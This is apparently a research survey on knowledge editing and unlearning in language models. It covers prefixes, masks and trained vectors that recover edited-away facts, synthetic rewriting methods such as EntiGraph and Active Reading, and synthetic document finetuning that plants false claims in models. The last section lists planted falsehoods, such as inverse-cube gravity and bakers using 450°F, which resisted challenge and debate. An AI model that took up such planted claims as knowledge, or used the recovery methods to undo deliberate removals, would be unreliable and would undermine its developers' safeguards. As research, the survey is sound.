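A fact's frequency predicts its resistance to overwriting moderately well in tests that change the prompt, at least in models trained on limited data. In tests that change the weights, frequency is a poor predictor of whether an edit will work on the exact prompt used to make it, but a better predictor of whether the original fact will survive in other wordings or formats. Developers who replace a common fact will therefore probably need more varied training examples, even if the first test suggests that the edit worked.

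The studies don't show how much of this effect comes from the number of exposures. Frequently seen facts also tend to appear in more varied wording and have more related facts, and models tend to be more confident in them. They may also be of a different type. Holding the relation constant, as the test on capitals does, helps control for fact type but not for the other differences.

Studies also need to control for the frequency of the replacement answer, which can have an effect in either direction. Models were less likely to adopt a city supplied in the prompt when that city was a frequent one, whereas Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits last longer when the new answer is a common word. If a study tends to pair popular facts with less likely replacements, popular facts could appear harder to overwrite even if their frequency has no effect.

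A direct test could extend the invented-biography experiment. Researchers would show a model some facts ten times as often as others, with the same relations and the same variety of wording, and then select facts from each group that the model knows equally well. They would train the model on replacement answers matched for frequency and starting probability, and count the exposures needed before it gives the new answer in several question formats. They would separately measure damage to other facts, to learn whether frequent facts are harder to change, cause more damage when changed, or both.

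## How the original answer comes back after an edit

After a successful edit, a model gives the new answer to the question used to make the edit. The original answer may still return if someone asks in a different way, if researchers search for a prompt or weight change that restores it, or if the model is trained on unrelated data. Several groups have recovered original answers through prompts and weight changes, and some of them argue that editing suppresses a fact without erasing it. Wen and Zhang rarely saw the original answer return during unrelated training and conclude that the editing method ROME erases it well.

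### Adding the original answer to the prompt

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "superficial editing" for edits that work when a prompt is given alone but fail when certain text comes before it. In the paper's example, an edit replaces Joe Biden with another name as US president, and the model completes "The President of the United States is" with the new name. When the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first, the model goes back to "Joe Biden".

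They tried three prefixes: a question of this kind, the original answer repeated several times, and a Wikipedia summary of the original answer. One measure counts how often the model gives the original answer, and another counts how often it finds the original answer more probable than the new one. On CounterFact questions, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave the original answer at these rates:

| Editing method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
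|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| MEND | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |

MEND, like MALMEN, uses a separately trained network to compute its edits. Without a prefix, all five methods succeeded on at least 98 percent of the questions. The second measure exceeded the first by at most about five points, so when the original answer became more likely than the new one, the model nearly always gave the original.

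These rates don't show how often edits revert in general, because Xie and colleagues edited facts with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and kept only the cases where a prefix brought back the original answer after at least one of these edits. The test was also small, since all the percentages for the Wikipedia prefix match whole numbers of cases out of 91.

The ranking of methods also depends on the questions. On zsRE, plain fine-tuning reverted to the original answer more often than the other methods with every prefix, at rates of 68 to 89 percent, but about a quarter of its edits had failed even without a prefix.

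The prefixes also name or describe the original answer, so the model may just be copying it, as models often copied the false capitals in the experiments described earlier. A useful control would put a different person or city in the prefix. If the model gave the original answer more often than it gave these other names when they were in the prefix, the difference would be evidence that it retains the original fact.

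However, copying can't explain every case where the original answer comes back. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) split the same question into tokens in alternative ways, and the original answer came back for 38.6 percent of them, even though the input didn't mention it.

### Inside the edited model

To find out how a prefix changes an edited model's answer, Xie and colleagues ran the model with and without the prefix, then copied individual vectors from the run with the prefix into the run without it. In the early layers, copying the vector at the end of the subject's name made the new answer less likely. In the later layers, copying the vector at the last position of the prompt made the original answer more likely than the new one.

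A few attention heads in those later layers added information about the original answer. Switching these heads off in the ROME-edited model lowered the original answer's average probability from 57 to 36 percent and raised the new answer's from 16 to 21 percent. The heads therefore contribute to the original answer's return, but it remained more probable than the new answer without them.

The researchers then separated each head's output matrix into directions and selected those that most increased the original answer's probability. In one head, the selected directions pointed to the original answer in 64 percent of cases and to the new one in about 5 percent. The selection itself favored the original answer, so this difference is weaker evidence than it appears. The heads could also be copying the name from the prefix, since attention carries information forward from earlier in the prompt.

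The construction of a ROME edit suggests another reason why a different prompt can bring back the old answer. In the notation used earlier, the edited matrix produces:

output for key k = W k + c (v_new − W k_edit)

W is the original matrix, k_edit is the key used to make the edit, and v_new is the value that leads to the new answer. c measures how strongly the current key, k, triggers the edit. When k equals k_edit, c is 1 and the output is v_new. A prompt that changes the key can lower c, which weakens the edit and leaves more of the original output. Parts of the original fact may also remain in the layers that ROME did not change.

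### One mask for many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked whether different edits depend on the same weights. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix. A one keeps the edited weight at that position, and a zero sets it to zero rather than restoring its old value.

For ROME, they trained the mask on 3,000 separate edits. They loaded each edit's own matrix in turn and kept it fixed, so training could change only the shared mask. The mask had to minimize:

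loss = β D + max(0, r − 0.10) + max(0, 3 − [log P(original) − log P(new)])

D measures how much the masked model's predictions differ from those of the model before editing, and β sets the weight of this term. The second term penalizes the mask if r, the share of weights it removes, exceeds 10 percent. The third term applies until the original answer is about 20 times as likely as the new one.

The researchers then applied the mask to edits that they had not used in training:

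| Model and method | Weights removed from one layer's matrix | Original answer beats new answer | Same top prediction as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, ROME | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, MEMIT | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

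Before masking, the original answer beat the new one in at most 7 percent of cases. For MEMIT, which edits several layers, masking only one of them reversed most edits.

Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts through attention. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer's score as the same layer had contributed to the original answer's score before the edit. Later attention layers then added much more support for the new answer, while later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. The mask removed most of this extra support from attention. When the researchers made new ROME edits with the mask in place, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent.

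These results show that the edits depend on shared weights, but they don't establish that attention works abnormally. In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, attention normally extracts the answer from the subject's vector. A much stronger signal in that vector would increase attention's contribution even if the later layers worked as usual.

The mask also affected general text prediction. On GPT-2 XL, it repaired some of the damage ROME had done, but on LLaMA-3.2 with MEMIT, it made text prediction worse than the edit alone had.

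### Recovery with the weights left alone

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered original answers without changing the edited weights. Their method, MEMENTO, trains a single set of 16 vectors for all facts and places them before each question. Training favors the original answer over the new one and moves the predictions closer to those of the unedited model, while limiting changes to unrelated text.

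The researchers trained the vectors on 1,000 edited facts and tested them on 1,000 others, using three models and five editing methods. With the vectors, the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's for an average of 80 percent of the test facts, compared with 73 percent with the mask from Holmov and colleagues. Vectors trained on one editing method also worked on the others, with average match rates of 74 to 83 percent.

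When the researchers replaced the vectors with a prefix of ordinary text tokens, the match rate was 49 percent. Such a prefix could work through a normal text interface, but finding it required access to the model's gradients. An ordinary user is unlikely to find one by accident.

MEMENTO seems to weaken the edit much as the equation above describes. In models edited with MEMIT, the prefix reduced the size of the edit's contribution at the edited layers by 64 to 87 percent. But the reduction was similar for facts that MEMENTO failed to recover, so weakening the edit is not always enough to bring back the original answer. This may be because the model never knew some of the original facts well.

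### What the recovery method adds

A recovery method trained on original answers might supply some of the information it seems to recover. Testing it on other facts rules out memorized individual answers as the explanation, but the method can still learn which answers are common. In the ROME mask experiment, the 1,700 test facts had only 204 different original answers and came from the same ten relations as the training facts. If a mask made the model favor "French" in questions about native languages, the model would sometimes give the original answer without recovering a stored fact.

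Holmov and colleagues tested the mask on ten relations that they had not used in training. In GPT-2 XL, the mask made the original answer beat the new one in 77 percent of cases, close to the 82 percent for relations used in training. In LLaMA-3.2, the rate fell from 79 percent for relations used in training to 59 percent for the others. Learning about particular relations therefore can't explain most of the GPT-2 XL result, but it may have contributed more in LLaMA-3.2.

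Requiring only that the original answer be more probable than the new one is also a fairly weak test. If the original answer has a probability of 0.02 and the new one 0.01, the edit counts as reversed, even though the model may give neither answer. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of only 0.045, so it had probably not learned many of them firmly. A better test of whether the model's earlier behavior has returned is whether its top prediction matches the one it made before the edit, though that earlier prediction may have been wrong.

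MEMENTO does more than undo edits, since it also raised the share of correct answers in unedited models from 35.8 to 55.1 percent, as graded by another language model. The vectors may help a model retrieve stored facts that it doesn't normally output. They may also make it more likely to answer directly or to give answers that were common in training.

Two of MEMENTO's results are hard to reconcile. With vectors trained on MEMIT edits, the share of unedited Llama 3's answers that began with the correct name rose from 29.1 to 71.8 percent, so the vectors must have changed at least 42.7 percent of its answers. Yet with the same vectors, the edited model matched the unedited model's usual top prediction for 84 percent of facts. The two tests may have used different facts, or the edited and unedited models may have responded differently to the vectors. Until this is clear, the 80 percent average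 is not a reliable estimate of how many known facts survive editing.

A stronger control would use a model that never learned the original facts. Researchers could teach invented facts to one copy of a model but not to another, then edit both copies to give the same false answers. They would train a recovery method on some of the facts and test it on the rest. If the method recovered the original answers more often from the copy that had learned them, the difference would show what had survived the edit.

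### Suppressed or erased

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the model's weights, U is the removal procedure, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The paper's example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that year instead, the weights after a complete removal should look no different. If someone could predict the correct year from the weights, some information would remain.

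*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a more practical criterion. It classifies knowledge as concealed if a prompt or trigger can bring it back without a weight update, and as erased otherwise. A fact that returns only after retraining therefore counts as erased, although under Deeb and Roger's definition it may still be in the weights. Some of the disagreement about whether a method erases facts comes from these different definitions of "erased".

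If a well-controlled method recovers the original answer after an edit, the edit did not remove all the information about it, though it may have removed some. Suppose a model can retrieve a fact in three ways and an edit destroys one of them. Removing the new answer's advantage might then let the other two restore the old answer. Baser and colleagues likewise caution that recovering a model's earlier behavior doesn't show that the knowledge remains intact in a particular internal representation.

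Failure to recover the original answer is also inconclusive, because the fact may be gone, the recovery method may be too weak, or the model may never have learned the fact.

### When nobody tries to recover it

When unrelated training erases an edit, a related or more common answer usually appears instead of the original one, even if the original fact often survives editing. In the Windows Mobile example described earlier, "Intel" replaced "Apple". Wen and Zhang report that the original answer was also unlikely to return after edits made with single-layer fine-tuning or MALMEN.

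*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment with a large difference between deliberate and incidental recovery. The researchers taught a model a secret and then suppressed it. A single training step on the secret raised its probability above 0.90, but after 50 steps on background text that never mentioned it, the probability was still below 0.0026.

An edit that has partly faded might explain this pattern. If later training lowers c from 1 to 0.4 in the equation above, the matrix still adds part of the new value and subtracts part of the old one. "Apple" would lose most of its advantage while "Microsoft" remained suppressed, which could make another technology company the most likely answer. Later training may also have changed the answer by altering the rest of the network, particularly since "Microsoft" had only a narrow lead before the edit.

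Researchers could test this by subtracting the original ROME weight change from the model's weights after it has trained on web text. If "Microsoft" returned, the remains of the edit had been suppressing it. If "Intel" remained the top answer, the later training alone had changed the answer.

Unrelated training can uncover a suppressed answer. Cheng and colleagues describe an attempt to edit a model to give the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language as English instead of French. The edited model answered "United States", but after unrelated fine-tuning it answered "English", the edit's intended answer rather than the original one. They suggest that other edits in the same batch had suppressed "English", and that fine-tuning removed this conflict.

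Original knowledge seems to return more easily after unlearning than after an edit. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data restored almost all of an unlearned model's earlier performance. The difference may arise because unlearning often suppresses a whole subject without installing a replacement for each answer. Once the suppression weakens, the model may have no strong alternative to the original answer.

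*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) provides evidence of such a reversal in a small network whose stored items the researchers could identify in the weights. After they erased an item, training on unrelated items could bring it back. During this training, the weights consistently moved along the same line as they had during the erasure, so random drift did not explain the recovery well. Large language models may behave differently, but the result shows that the original information can return without any training aimed at it.

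### Ordinary fine-tuning on false answers

The mask and MEMENTO experiments don't show whether original answers survive ordinary fine-tuning on false statements. Holmov and colleagues tested only ROME and MEMIT, and all five methods in the MEMENTO study share much of MEMIT's procedure. These methods change a few chosen matrices in similar ways, which may be why one mask or prefix can reverse many edits. Full fine-tuning can change every layer, so a single mask or prefix may not reverse its effects.

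The prefix experiments provide some direct evidence, because Xie and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning along with other methods. The original answer often came back after fine-tuning too, but the selection of cases and the possibility of copying limit what this shows.

Deeb and Roger provide a better test. They wrote multiple-choice questions about facts learned in pretraining, including the years of major twentieth-century events, and chose facts for which knowing some answers would give little help in guessing the others. They trained Llama 3 8B on plain statements of every wrong answer, and also on other material to protect its general knowledge. They then retrained the model on the correct answers to four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest.

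Retraining raises accuracy on its own if it teaches a model how to approach the test. Deeb and Roger therefore gave the original model the same retraining and calculated:

recovery rate = accuracy of the altered model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

Both accuracies refer to the questions left out of retraining. The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method tested on pretraining facts, including training on false answers, if the method did little damage to other knowledge. Fine-tuning on false answers had therefore hidden the correct answer for most of these facts without removing it.

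Unlike ordinary counterfactual fine-tuning, Deeb and Roger's training used several wrong answers per question, so no single replacement became dominant. It also initially lowered accuracy less than the other methods did. Their test listed the correct answer among the options, and recognizing it there is easier than producing it unaided. SDF trains on far more text for each false claim and might weaken the original fact more. A closer test would use SDF on many facts, retrain the model on the true answers to some of them, and then ask open questions about the others.

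Deeb and Roger repeated their procedure with randomly generated birthdays that they had first taught the model by fine-tuning. The results suggested that unlearning removed these facts more thoroughly than facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may therefore overestimate how well a method removes pretraining knowledge.

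## Teaching a small corpus through large-scale synthetic rewriting

A document on a niche subject usually states each fact only once or twice, whereas well-known facts appear in pretraining data in many forms. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) gives the example of a new area of mathematics that only a few textbooks cover. A model can learn an established area, such as linear algebra, from lecture notes, forum answers and working code as well as textbooks. The paper proposes using a language model to write varied texts based on the few documents available, then continuing pretraining on those texts.

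Training on the documents alone tends to work poorly. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports in 2024, a period its training data did not cover. After 40 passes over the articles, the model correctly answered only 11 percent of questions about them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model more likely to hallucinate (state false information).

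### From 1.3 million tokens to 455 million

Yang and colleagues call their method EntiGraph. First, a language model reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts. The model then receives the document again, along with two or three of those entities, and writes about how they are related in it. The number of possible passages grows quickly with the number of entities. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. These combinations supply much of the variety, so the model doesn't have to keep rephrasing the same paragraph.

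The source documents were 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. They contain 1.3 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of what developers typically use to adapt a model to a field such as medicine or law. GPT-4-Turbo generated 455 million tokens of synthetic text from them, about 350 times the original amount. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on two passes through this text, mixed with general web text, and tested it on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions.

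They also tested retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt:

| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 39.49% |
| Trained on EntiGraph text | 56.22% |
| Original model with retrieval | 60.35% |
| Trained on EntiGraph text, with retrieval | 62.60% |

EntiGraph training raised accuracy by 16.73 percentage points and retrieval raised it by 20.86, so training provided 80 percent of the gain from having access to the documents. Retrieval found the right article for nearly every question, but an 8-billion-weight model still missed many answers with the text in its prompt. GPT-4 scored 86.09 percent when it had the whole article. The multiple-choice format raises all these scores. If the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know an answer, its score of 56.22 percent after training corresponds to knowing about 42 percent of the answers,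 up from 19 percent before.

Each doubling of the number of synthetic tokens raised accuracy by roughly the same number of points. Training on only the original documents made the model slightly worse. Training on plain paraphrases helped, but accuracy rose more slowly than with EntiGraph. The researchers describe the paraphrase results as leveling off early, but they stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrases, less than a tenth of the amount they used for EntiGraph.

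### A model of the scaling curve

Rewriting adds no information that the documents lack, but Yang and colleagues suggest that it helps this much because it rearranges the information. If one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C, a model that trains on both may not learn how A relates to C. A synthetic passage about A and C can state that connection directly.

They express this idea as a simple mathematical model. The source documents state some relations between ordered pairs of entities, and the language model has learned only the relations it has trained on. At each step, EntiGraph picks a pair at random. If a chain of stated relations leads from the first entity to the second, the new text links the first entity to every other entity in the chain. If there is no chain, nothing changes. Accuracy is the share of all pairs whose relation the language model has learned.

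Suppose that the documents mention four entities and state three relations: A to B, B to C, and C to D. There are 12 ordered pairs, so the model starts with an accuracy of 25 percent. Three more relations follow from the chains: A to C, A to D, and B to D. EntiGraph adds A to D only if it picks that exact pair, which has a 1 in 12 chance at each step, and the same is true of B to D. It adds A to C if it picks either A and C or A and D, because the chain from A to D passes through C. The expected accuracy after t picks is:

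[3 + (1 − (10/12)ᵗ) + 2(1 − (11/12)ᵗ)] / 12

| Picks | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% |
| 3 | 32.3% |
| 6 | 37.3% |
| 12 | 43.2% |
| 24 | 47.8% |
| 48 | 49.7% |

Between 3 and 24 picks, each doubling adds about five points, so the curve looks nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. It then flattens at 50 percent because nothing in the documents leads from D back to A or between the other reversed pairs.

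The general formula adds up many such terms:

accuracy after t picks ≈ p + C [1 − Σₖ μₖ (1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

Here p is the share of relations that the documents state, and C is the share that rewriting can eventually add. Each aₖ is the chance that one pick adds a given missing relation of kind k, and μₖ is the proportion of missing relations of that kind. In the example, p and C are both 3/12. A third of the missing relations have a 2/12 chance of being added per pick, and the rest have a 1/12 chance.

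The formula closely fits the measured results up to 455 million tokens. This fit is fairly weak evidence for the explanation, because a sum of this kind can fit many curves that rise quickly and then slow down. Accuracy was also still rising at the end, so the experiment did not test the predicted ceiling. The mathematical model does not include forgetting, since a relation stays known once the language model has trained on it, so it describes how a language model acquires a body of knowledge but does not predict how long that knowledge lasts.

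### What the writing model contributes

Because GPT-4 wrote the text, the smaller model could have learned some of GPT-4's own knowledge from it. This can't explain the whole gain, since GPT-4 scored only 51.30 percent without the documents, less than the model trained on its text. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), reports a stronger test in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the passages instead. Accuracy was lower at each amount of text but rose at the same rate with each doubling. At 334 million tokens, it was still higher than GPT-4's score without the documents.

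For the thesis, the researchers also checked the synthetic text for errors by reading 150 randomly chosen sentences. They judged about half to be subjective, often because the sentences interpreted a story. The source documents supported 94.4 percent of the others (95 percent confidence interval 88.9 to 98.6). Yang describes these sentences as consistently factual, but if one in twenty is unsupported, a corpus of 455 million tokens contains a great many false statements. If these errors vary, few would reinforce one another, so they may do less harm than one would expect from the error rate.

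EntiGraph's advantage over paraphrasing probably comes more from which facts it brings together than from how it words them. Only 0.24 percent of the eight-token sequences in the EntiGraph text also appeared in the source document, compared with 0.51 percent for the paraphrases, so the paraphrases had also replaced nearly all of the original wording. This fits the earlier finding by Lee and colleagues that explaining material in a different way is more useful than paraphrasing it.

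EntiGraph also worked on 15 technical lecture transcripts totaling 124,000 tokens. Training on up to 32 million synthetic tokens raised accuracy on exam questions from 48.26 to 53.87 percent.

### Newer methods

EntiGraph prompts a model with the same kind of question about every document. Active Reading, introduced in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges et al., 2025), instead prompts a model to suggest ways of studying each document, such as putting events on a timeline or comparing a concept with a familiar one. The model then applies each suggestion separately to produce training text. In one version, the prompt also specifies the kind of test to prepare for, such as a trivia competition.

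The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 4 billion words of text from each rewriting method and tested it on 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia:

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% |
| Active Reading, aimed at trivia | 66.3% |
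| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9% |

Paraphrasing and question-and-answer text both leveled off here, while Active Reading kept improving. The number of tested facts each method covered does not seem to explain the difference, because the question-and-answer text covered the most. On questions about company finances, many of which required reasoning, Active Reading reached 26.8 percent, well below the 44.4 percent the original model scored with the documents in its prompt.

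The Wikipedia result may not show how well a model learns entirely new facts. Lin and colleagues point out that this information had probably appeared several times in the pretraining data, so Active Reading may partly have strengthened facts that the model had already learned weakly. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that a model learns such facts much faster than others.

Simpler methods can do about as well. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same seven prompts for every document, including prompts for a case study, a discussion between two readers and a teacher's explanation. Trained on 455 million tokens generated from the QuALITY documents, their model scored 57.03 percent, compared with 51.75 percent for Active Reading and the 56.22 percent that Yang and colleagues had reported for EntiGraph. The lead over EntiGraph is small enough to be due to chance, but Tang and colleagues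 generated their text with a weaker model that costs about a fiftieth as much to use as GPT-4-Turbo.

Plain rewording also came closer to more elaborate rewriting on an easier test, which asked questions about 200 short Wikipedia passages whose text contains the answers word for word. A 7-billion-weight model scored 86.86 percent after training on 120 million tokens of rephrased passages. With the seven prompts, it scored 91.27 percent, almost the same as when it was given the passages along with the questions. The benefit of more elaborate rewriting therefore depends on how much information the model must connect to answer a question.

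Another approach, SEAL, trains the writing model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its text improves the other model's answers. It did best with small amounts of text but reached only 74.23 percent on the same passages at 120 million tokens. Its output had become repetitive, probably because the training favored a few successful patterns.

### Questions or documents

Zhao and colleagues instead used small fine-tuning sets, usually between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. They trained nearly 700 versions of Gemini 1.5 on facts about real and invented subjects, presented as articles, questions and answers, role-play or reasoning problems. Each fact had about 10,000 characters of training text, whatever the format. They kept only test questions that the model could answer reliably when the information was in its prompt.

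Question-and-answer data gave the best or nearly the best results on every kind of test except reasoning. It even beat articles at teaching models to fill in missing details in articles, so matching training and test formats can't fully explain its advantage. Articles were among the least effective formats, although they resemble pretraining data more closely. Numbers were harder to learn than names or categories, and the models had trouble reasoning with new facts even after seeing examples of such reasoning. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though the training text grew proportionally and the models made more passes through it.

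This appears to conflict with EntiGraph, which uses no question-and-answer text, but the amount of data may explain much of the difference. Zhao and colleagues expect different trends in continued pretraining. A model trained on 27 million tokens of question-and-answer text from GPT-4-Turbo scored 52.99 percent on QuALITY, and Yang and colleagues found that this text outperformed EntiGraph at that size. Question-and-answer text seems to work efficiently at small token counts, perhaps because each example trains the model to retrieve one fact, but it seems to run out of useful variety sooner than text that keeps connecting facts in new ways.

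The two formats also work well together. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) combines synthetic questions with synthetic documents and finds that accuracy keeps rising with more text and with better models to generate it. Its full method also includes generating documents around particular questions. On QuALITY, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat retrieval by a relative 4.4 percent (for example, 62.6 percent rather than 60). Across three datasets and several models, training beat retrieval in five of six settings.

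### Cost and replay

EntiGraph produces about 1.7 million tokens for each article. At that rate, rewriting all 6 million Wikipedia articles would take about 10 trillion tokens, as many as some models' entire pretraining. Lin and colleagues trained WikiExpert, a version of Llama with 8 billion weights, on about 1 trillion synthetic tokens and 1 trillion tokens of general pretraining data. They made four passes through both, for a total of 8 trillion tokens. The model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3 to 23.5 percent, while a Llama model about 50 times its size scored 17.1 percent.

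The general data is a form of replay, and its importance depends on scale. In the smaller Active Reading experiments, it made up 10 percent of training, and accuracy on the target questions was a couple of points higher without it. But when the researchers added 16 times as many Wikipedia documents, accuracy on the original questions dropped sharply. They raised the learning rate 30-fold, which helped the model learn more but damaged its existing abilities. They then added much more general data.

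In a series of these runs, the model always trained for the equivalent of 5,000 steps on the target documents, but the researchers reduced these documents from 80 to 2.5 percent of the data by adding equal amounts of other Wikipedia material and general text. Accuracy on a separate set of common questions recovered, as expected from replay. Accuracy on the target documents also recovered, which was less expected. The most diluted run was 32 times as long as the least diluted one, so the experiment does not show whether the general text, the other Wikipedia material or the wider spacing of the target documents was responsible.

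Replay did not preserve all of WikiExpert's earlier abilities. Although half of its training data was general text, its score fell from 48.0 to 39.4 percent on a programming test and from 54.4 to 48.6 percent on mathematical word problems.

A model can also write its own replay data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that training on this text along with the new material greatly reduces the loss of earlier abilities if the model has enough capacity for both. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) reports that larger models trained with its method learned more new material on four benchmarks than those trained with competing methods, and matched the best of them on 14 tests of earlier abilities. Both studies address whether a model keeps what it already knew, not whether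 the new knowledge lasts.

### Evidence on durability

The main experiments on EntiGraph, Active Reading and the seven-prompt method all measure recall soon after training. In their main comparison, Lin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 steps and reported its best score, which would hide any loss later in the run. None of these experiments trains the finished model on unrelated text and then repeats the questions, and published tests of that kind are hard to find.

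The closest thing to a durability test is the instruction tuning that Yang and colleagues gave their EntiGraph model. Afterward, the model could summarize a QuALITY article from only its title and author. When asked for more detail, it included more of the article's main points with a small increase in false claims, while a model first trained on the unaltered articles mostly added false claims. Some of the knowledge therefore survived further training, but the researchers did not compare answers to the same questions before and after instruction tuning, so the amount lost is unknown.

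In the diluted Active Reading run, the target documents made up only a fortieth of the data, but they recurred throughout training. There were about 6,000 of them and each batch held 1,024 sequences, so if each sequence drew on one document, a given document would have returned about every 230 steps. The run shows that a model can keep thousands of documents' worth of facts while learning much else, as long as it continues to see them, but it does not test whether the facts last once that exposure stops.

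Smaller experiments give little reason to assume that varied text alone makes facts durable. O'Neill and colleagues found no clear benefit from a fact's own wording once the model was trained on other facts, although they used 24 examples per fact, far fewer than these methods produce. The corpus that the model trains on next could matter more. When Palit and colleagues trained a pretrained model on documents about new people or products, without replay, its recall of older facts first rose slightly and then fell. The training had made the model favor answers over other continuations, which briefly helped with facts for which it already ranked the correct answer above the other possible answers. If a retention test stops too early, researchers could mistake this rise for durability.

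The evidence on deliberate removal is somewhat better. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) applies the same unlearning procedure to real faces and landmarks that text-and-image models knew from pretraining and to invented ones added by fine-tuning. Performance on the invented ones collapsed much faster. The paper suggests that facts added in this way are relatively isolated from the rest of a model's knowledge. EntiGraph is designed to connect facts, so facts taught with it might hold up better, but the experiment did not include that kind of training.

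Testing this would be fairly cheap, because Yang and colleagues have released their trained model and synthetic text. Researchers could train one copy of Llama on EntiGraph text and another on paraphrases, stopping the EntiGraph copy when its accuracy on QuALITY matched the other's. They would then train both on the same general text, with the QuALITY articles removed, and retest them at intervals. Also testing both models on pretraining facts that they initially answered equally well would show how much of any loss was specific to the new material.

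## How closely planted false facts come to resemble pretraining knowledge

The rewriting methods in the previous section teach a model the content of source documents. SDF uses a similar technique to teach a false claim, which often means overriding something the model has already learned. Slocum and colleagues tested how closely claims taught this way resemble knowledge from pretraining. They compared SDF with asserting the claim in the prompt and with editing the weights using AlphaEdit, both of which need less compute.

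### From a claim to 40,000 documents

SDF starts with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting evidence and consequences, because a bare claim leaves too much open. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, the documents would have to be consistent about whether a year was still the same length. A language model then lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, generates specific ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them.

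For each claim, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with a LoRA adapter on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document began with a short tag that the model read but did not learn to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, the trained model too often mentioned the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

They planted 24 claims, each in its own copy of the model:

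| Type of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022 |
| Event after the training data ends | 5 | The Syrian government crushed an uprising in December 2024 |

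For the prompting comparison, another language model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the universe context into single-sentence edits, which suit the method poorly because it works best when replacing one short answer with another. A sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52 to 48 percent" means little alone, but adding context makes the edit less precise. The complexity of the claims may therefore partly explain AlphaEdit's poor results in this study.

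### Using a claim and defending it

One planted claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether models would use this claim without being asked about it directly, the researchers asked them to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. A language model judged whether each response matched the false claim or the true fact, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses.

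SDF and prompting both did well on these indirect tests, although egregious claims had less influence on practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. Some SDF claims affected answers on distant topics. For example, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. The claims also affected answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, even though all the synthetic documents were in English.

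False facts planted through SDF withstood challenges better than those supplied by prompting. When the researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should rely on common sense, the prompted model correctly answered that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, but the SDF model still answered that it had passed. Most SDF claims also survived a four-turn debate with another model and a request to find the errors in a text that stated them. More reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B switched between the false and true versions partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases.

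Evidence weakened planted facts more than argument did. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, SDF models became much less likely to give the false answer. Pretraining facts had a similar weakness. For most types of claim, search results supporting the false version moved the original model toward the false answer, even when it had learned the truth in pretraining.

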